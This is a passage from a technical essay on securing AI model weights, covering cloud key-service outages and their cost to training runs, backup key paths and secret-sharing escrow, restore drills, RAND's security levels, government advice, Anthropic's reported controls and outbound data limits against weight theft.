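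Two other outages show the same dependence on surrounding services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* covers a failure in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. It doesn't mention KMS, but the service that issues temporary credentials failed twice, for 88 minutes each time, and a job without valid credentials can't call KMS. DynamoDB was unreachable for almost three hours. The hierarchical keyring stores its wrapped branch keys there, so a server whose cached copy had expired couldn't have decrypted its shards even with KMS working normally. New virtual machines failed to start or had trouble connecting for much of a 14-hour period.

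In August 2026, maintenance on fiber cables overloaded the network between Google's data centers in Oregon. Google Cloud (2026) puts the whole incident at 2 hours 22 minutes. Google Cloud's *Service Health* lists Cloud KMS as affected for 43 minutes and the permission system for 1 hour 16 minutes. Loading an encrypted checkpoint requires both, so the longer figure better indicates how long the keys may have been unreachable.

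### What a three-hour outage costs a training run

Take a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, the size of Meta's Llama 3 run, at an assumed price of $3 per GPU per hour. An idle hour costs $48,000, so three idle hours cost $144,000. The cluster pays this only if it fails during the outage and needs its data key to restart. With a failure every 2.8 hours on average, and failures at random times, the probability of at least one in three hours is

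1 − e^(−3 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 66 percent.

If the job can still save checkpoints during the outage, it loses only the time between the first failure and the end of the outage. That loss averages 1.2 hours, or about $56,000, over all cases, including those with no failure.

The loss is larger if saving also requires KMS, as it does when every new checkpoint needs a data key. A job that fails two hours into the outage then loses those two hours of work and spends another hour idle. The total is three hours no matter when the job fails, so the expected cost rises to 66 percent of $144,000, or about $95,000.

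The owner can avoid the extra loss by letting the training machines wrap data keys without KMS. AWS and Google offer asymmetric root keys, whose public half the owner can download in advance. A training machine generates its own data key and wraps it with the public key, and only unwrapping needs the HSM. If cloud storage is down too, the job can write the encrypted shards to local disks. However, asymmetric keys don't support the encryption context, and the owner has to rely on the machine's own random number generator.

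Permanently losing a key costs far more than an outage. If the owner lost every checkpoint at the end of the 54-day run and had no weights left on any GPU, repeating the run would take 20.7 million GPU-hours, or $62 million, which is 432 times the cost of three idle hours. An owner with a limited budget should protect against key deletion first.

### Second paths to the data key

Each remedy covers only some kinds of loss. The table applies only if the job can still reach the encrypted shards, which was doubtful in June 2025 because Google's storage was also affected.

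| Remedy | Files encrypted again by an attacker | Deleted root key | Outage in one region | Worldwide outage at one provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second root key at another provider | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-Region root key | No | Yes, if one copy survives | Yes | No |
| Offline escrow key | No | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Yes, but slowly |
| Copy that nobody can change | Yes | No | No | No |
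| Data key cached for three hours | No | For three hours | For three hours | For three hours |

**Two root keys.** The training machine wraps the same data key twice and stores both results beside the shards:

wrapped key 1 = Encrypt(root key A, data key)

wrapped key 2 = Encrypt(root key B, data key)

Either root key is enough to read the checkpoint. The owner loses access only by losing both, but a thief needs only one. If the two are independent, the probabilities combine differently:

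P(loss) = P(loss of A) × P(loss of B)

P(theft) ≈ P(theft through A) + P(theft through B)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each root key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost in a year and a 1 in 100 chance of being misused by an intruder. Adding a second key reduces the chance of loss to 1 in a million but doubles the chance of misuse to about 1 in 50. The risk of misuse may more than double because the second provider's account often gets less attention, with older permissions and no alerts. The owner has to apply the same key policy and watch the log in both places.

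The first formula fails if one event can destroy both keys, such as a cleanup script that runs with administrator rights in both accounts. The keys need different administrators as well as different providers.

Each regional copy of a multi-Region key has its own key policy. AWS doesn't delete the original while any copy exists, so one mistaken request can't destroy them all. But every copy belongs to the same AWS account, so an intruder who controls the account can schedule the deletion of each one. An owner can't convert an ordinary root key into a multi-Region key and would have to create a new one and rewrap the data keys.

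A copy of the key in a second region helps only if the shards are stored there too. Storing 800 GB there costs little compared with idle GPUs, but the key policy must be as strict as in the first region, because an intruder will use whichever copy has the weaker policy. An owner who monitors only the main region's log won't see the key being used in the second.

**Caching.** Letting servers cache the data key for longer would have kept them working through the June outage, but a server that lost its permission could also have kept using the key for three hours. A crash erases any cache in the training program's own memory, so the key would have to be kept in a separate process or on another machine, where an intruder has more time to find it. Training software can often avoid the problem by copying the state from healthy GPUs, which doesn't require a key.

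### Splitting an escrow key

Escrow means leaving a spare key with someone else for emergencies. The root key can't go into escrow if it can't leave the HSM, but the owner can create a separate key pair for the purpose. The training job wraps every data key with the public half and stores the wrapped keys beside the shards. The private half stays offline and is needed only if the root key fails.

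One person who held the private key could decrypt all 500 checkpoints, or lose the key. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir invented in 1979, divides it among several people so that a chosen number of them must cooperate. For three out of five, the owner treats the key as a number s, picks two random numbers a and b, and computes

f(x) = s + a·x + b·x² (mod p)

where p is a prime number larger than any possible key, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The five people receive f(1) to f(5). Three points determine a curve of this form, so any three people can find f(0), which is s. Two people learn nothing about s, because some curve through their points fits every possible key.

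With small numbers, let s = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and p = 17. The first three shares are 15, 16 and 10. Their holders compute

3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7.

Suppose each share has a 10 percent chance of being lost over the years. The owner loses the escrow key if at least three of the five shares are lost, and the chance of that is 0.9 percent. If a thief has a 1 percent chance of getting any one share, the chance of getting three is about 1 in 100,000. Both figures assume that the shares are independent, which they aren't if five employees keep them in the same office building, where a single fire or burglary could affect them all.

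Three dishonest holders can decrypt every checkpoint whose shards they can copy, and the KMS won't log it. Recombining the shares also puts the whole private key on one machine, so the owner should use an isolated machine, unwrap only the data keys needed, and then replace the escrow key. Replacing it means rewrapping 500 data keys and deleting the old wrapped copies, but not re-encrypting any weights.

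### Copies that nobody can change

None of the key-related remedies helps against Codefinger's method, because the owner still has the keys but the original ciphertext is gone. Versioning keeps that ciphertext, but an intruder with permission to delete old versions can remove it. S3's Object Lock prevents such deletions. In its strict setting, compliance mode, not even the account's owner can delete a locked version before a chosen date.

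At an assumed 2 cents per GB per month, a locked copy of the finished weights costs $16 a month, and locked copies of all 500 checkpoints cost $8,000 a month. Most owners would lock the final weights and a few of the most recent training checkpoints. The wrapped data keys need the same protection. If they are stored in separate files and an attacker overwrites them, the locked shards become as unreadable as if the root key had been deleted.

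The drawback of a lock is that it delays the cleanup after a data key leaks. The remedy in the AWS KMS case was to re-encrypt the weights and delete every old shard, but the owner can't delete a locked shard until the lock expires. A lock of 30 to 90 days is a reasonable compromise for a checkpoint in regular use. It leaves time to discover an attack like the one by Codefinger, which threatened to delete files within seven days, without keeping files encrypted under a leaked key for years.

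### Restore drills

An untested backup may have failed years ago, for example because someone changed the second root key's policy or a holder of an escrow share left the company. The June 2025 outage also disabled some of the tools that people use in an emergency. According to GitLab's *Incident Review*, the software company couldn't open a support case because Google's web console was down, and it had gaps in its own metrics. Google didn't publish its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also affected its status page.

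An owner could run the following drill every three months:

1. Pick an old checkpoint at random and deny a test job access to its usual root key.
2. Follow written instructions stored outside the cloud provider, using only people who would be on call at night.
3. Unwrap the data key through the second path, decrypt all 160 shards and compare them with the recorded hashes.
4. Load the model and check that it gives the expected answers to a few fixed prompts.
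5. Record how long each step took and which permissions were missing.

The test job should decrypt all 160 shards, because any of them may depend on a different data key or have been overwritten. It should wait a random time before retrying a failed request, and lengthen the wait after each failure. In its report, Google attributes the slow recovery in Iowa partly to software that lacked such delays, and 1,000 servers retrying at once could overload a key service in the same way.

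A recovery drill also creates a risk, because it shows staff how to read a checkpoint without the ordinary root key. For a few hours, more people than usual have access to the escrow procedure, and a data key sits on a test machine. The owner can limit the risk by running the drill on a checkpoint that is already public, with a separate escrow key made for the purpose. The real escrow key then stays offline, but its holders still need to confirm regularly that they have their shares.

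## RAND's security levels and what AI developers say they do

The number of these controls a developer needs depends on who might attack. The usual terms for discussing this come from RAND, an American research organization. RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, interviewed about 30 experts, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers each should stop.

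### Five levels of attacker

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What RAND asks of encryption and keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | At least 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Keys and weights on machines that no other organization uses |
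| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A key created and kept inside a trusted execution environment, which also decrypts the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No alternative way to recover a key |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND bases the levels on expert judgment and offers them as a rough guide, not a standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

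Encryption is only one of dozens of measures, partly because it protects only encrypted copies. RAND lists taking a less secure extra copy as one way to steal weights, and at SL2 it bans weights from laptops. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. Someone who steals such a laptop may not need the root key to get the weights.

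### Where the levels conflict with common key arrangements

AWS KMS, used as in the earlier cases, would probably satisfy the SL2 rule on keys. At SL3, RAND rules out devices shared with other organizations for anything critical to the weights' security, and names encryption keys as an example. Read strictly, this rule excludes the shared KMS HSMs. A CloudHSM key store may not qualify either, because the data key still passes through a shared service host. If it doesn't, the developer would have to use a dedicated HSM directly.

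That requirement is hard to justify given the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. A dedicated HSM mainly helps against attackers inside the cloud provider, not insiders at the developer. RAND's other SL3 measures address the developer's insiders better. For instance, they allow at most 20 people to copy the weights and require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy.

The SL4 rule is hard to apply to a fleet. If a key never leaves the protected environment that created it, each of the 1,000 servers in the running example needs its own key and its own encrypted copy of the 800 GB. A key broker like the one in the Weight Custody Manifest is more practical. It sends the same data key to every approved machine, but the key then also exists outside those machines, which breaks RAND's rule as written. RAND also requires protection against physical attacks, and it said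 that confidential computing on GPUs lacked this protection in 2024.

SL5's ban on alternative ways to recover a key conflicts with the precautions in the Codefinger case, because it rules out escrow shares and a second root key at another provider. Without them, losing one root key could destroy every checkpoint of a training run that cost $62 million. RAND accepts this risk because it puts security well ahead of availability at SL5. Most developers face deleted keys more often than they face top-priority state operations, so they should adopt this rule only for models whose theft would be more dangerous than their loss.

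RAND also recommends developing "HSM-like devices" with an interface specialized for machine learning. Such a device could keep both the keys and the weights inside and return only the model's answers. Ordinary HSMs cannot do this because running the model takes far more computing power than unwrapping a key.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, might one day offer another solution. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic and the security company Irregular judge it too immature for the scale and speed that large models need, so the weights must be fully decrypted. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, presents the paper as a more detailed version of RAND's brief advice on confidential computing.

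### RAND's 2026 design for secure data centers

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology then available. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 facilities for running finished models and claims that developers can build them today with proven technologies.

The design divides a facility into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, control what passes between them. Wherever data cross a boundary, RAND also calls for formally verified protocols, which have a mathematical proof like the one for the AWS KMS domain.

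A server behind an inbound diode could receive the encrypted shards but couldn't use an outside service to unwrap their key, because a Decrypt request needs traffic in both directions. The HSM would have to be in the same part of the facility, or staff would have to bring the key in. This is an inference from how diodes work; RAND's summary of the design doesn't list it as a requirement.

An intruder with stolen cloud credentials couldn't reach an HSM inside the facility. But RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Researchers who change their evaluation code several times a day couldn't work in such a facility. The separate *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its terminology from RAND's 2024 report and argues that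 AI developers need standards that reduce their productivity less and can be updated.

### Advice from the NSA and its partners

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) contains the most direct official advice to use an HSM. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organizations to encrypt stored model weights and keep the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption".

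The advice is for organizations that run someone else's models on their own premises or in a private cloud. The bank in the Weight Custody Manifest case is a typical reader. A developer can use the same advice, but the agencies didn't write it for training clusters that save a new checkpoint every few hours. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, covers facilities for training models as well as running them.

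The agencies' advice is sound but doesn't specify a key hierarchy. They also suggest storing the weights in an isolated zone or "using an HSM". For a large model, using an HSM makes sense only as part of envelope encryption.

Some of their other recommendations match the earlier cases closely:

- Keep encrypted copies and hashes of every release, and store the keys somewhere else, so that one break-in doesn't yield both.
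- Restrict access to the weights to a few privileged users and require two people to act together.
- Delete keys irretrievably once a process that exposes the model has finished. For a server, that means clearing the data key from memory after loading.
- Encrypt safetensors files to protect their integrity as well as their secrecy. This works only with authenticated encryption, a condition the agencies don't mention.

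### What Anthropic reports

AI companies publish policies that tie a model's abilities to the security it needs. RAND reviewed such policies in 2024, including early versions from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that they didn't yet contain concrete plans for security measures. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" security standard. It reported using more than 100 controls to protect the weights.

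The table separates what Anthropic promised or planned from what it reported as already in place.

| Control | Commitment or plan | Reported practice in May 2025 | Details not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Expected as part of the standard | Listed among the network security measures | Who holds the keys, and whether an HSM protects them |
| Two-person approval | Keep access to the weights to a minimum | An employee gives a reason, uses a physical security key and gets a second person's approval, which expires automatically | How automated jobs get access |
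| Limits on outbound data | Keep improving them until theft before detection is very difficult | "Preliminary" limits, with blocking of suspicious traffic | The permitted rate |

A control may exist even if the developer hasn't published its details. RAND advises developers at SL4 to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive, so a well-protected company might publish less than a careless one. For the same reason, what Anthropic has or hasn't published doesn't show which controls OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other developer uses.

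Anthropic's practices are also self-reported. The company says that outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its controls and suggested important improvements, and that it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses.

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers. RAND includes insiders at SL3, while ASL-3 covers only "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to the systems that process the weights. An employee who has that access, or can request it for a limited time, is a "sophisticated" insider and outside the standard's scope. The standard therefore doesn't cover the engineer in the Capital One case who can start an evaluation job, although two-person approval may still stop him. Anthropic's definitions come from version 2.2 of its policy, which it comprehensively rewrote in February 2026, so they may no longer apply.

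Anthropic also says it is building systems that use attestation to decide exactly which software may use the encryption keys. This design resembles the key brokers in the Weight Custody Manifest case. Anthropic describes it as work in progress, so the statement is not evidence that its servers already do this.

### Outbound limits compared with encryption

Anthropic describes its limits on outbound data as more specific to model weights than its other controls. These limits take advantage of the weights' large size. The next table shows how long a thief would need to send the example checkpoint under different limits. The 200 GB column is for a copy the thief has compressed to 4 bits per weight, which RAND says still performs decently.

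| Outbound limit | 800 GB checkpoint | 200 GB compressed copy | 32-byte data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.8 hours | 27 minutes | Under a microsecond |
| 5 percent of 800 GB per year, about 10 kilobits per second | 20 years | 5 years | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 kilobits per second | 41 years | 10 years | 0.05 seconds |
| 400 KB per hour | 228 years | 57 years | 0.3 seconds |

The 5 percent limit is RAND's example for SL4, and RAND wants hardware to enforce it, such as a cable that can't carry more. The limit of 400 KB per hour is RAND's example for a research server at SL3. RAND estimates that people read at most about 100 bits per second, so a researcher who only reads the results would hardly notice this limit. The remaining figure comes from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which argues that defenders can tolerate small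 leaks. At 5 kilobits per second, stealing a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take more than three years.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that has little effect on legitimate users, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The critics have a point where a model serves many users, because a limit of 10 kilobits per second would make a commercial data center useless. At about 4 bytes of text per token, it allows some 320 tokens per second, enough for about seven simultaneous conversations at the speed measured in the CryptoTensors case.

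If each of the 1,000 servers instead had its own limit of 5 percent of the weights a year, an intruder who controlled them all could send a different part from each and have the full 800 GB in about a week. The developer therefore has to limit the fleet's total output or find another way to detect servers that send something other than answers.

RAND's example for researchers has a similar problem. RAND suggests an annual total below 1 percent of the weights' size, or 8 GB in the example, but also allows 1 GB per month for each of up to 50 accounts. A single account could exceed the annual total in nine months. If all 50 worked together, or one intruder controlled them, they could send out the 200 GB compressed copy in four months. The allowance leaves no safety margin, although RAND advises a large one because a thief may find a quarter of the weights useful.

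The weights are already decrypted on a serving machine, so only an outbound network limit can slow an intruder there. If someone steals a backup disk, only encryption protects the weights. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, each of which must hold if the other fails. Encryption and an outbound limit together meet this requirement for stored checkpoints, but not for a running model.

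The data key can be sent out under any of the limits in less than a second, and it may not have to cross the network at all. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, which can reveal encryption keys.

A stolen data key is useless without the encrypted shards, so the limit has to cover every copy of the shards, as in the Capital One case. An owner who stores a copy in a second region in case of outages can easily overlook it.

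The owner can avoid the problem by encrypting the outside backup under a different data key, which the serving machines have no permission to unwrap. A key stolen from one of those machines then can't decrypt the backup. This requires only one more pass over the 800 GB.
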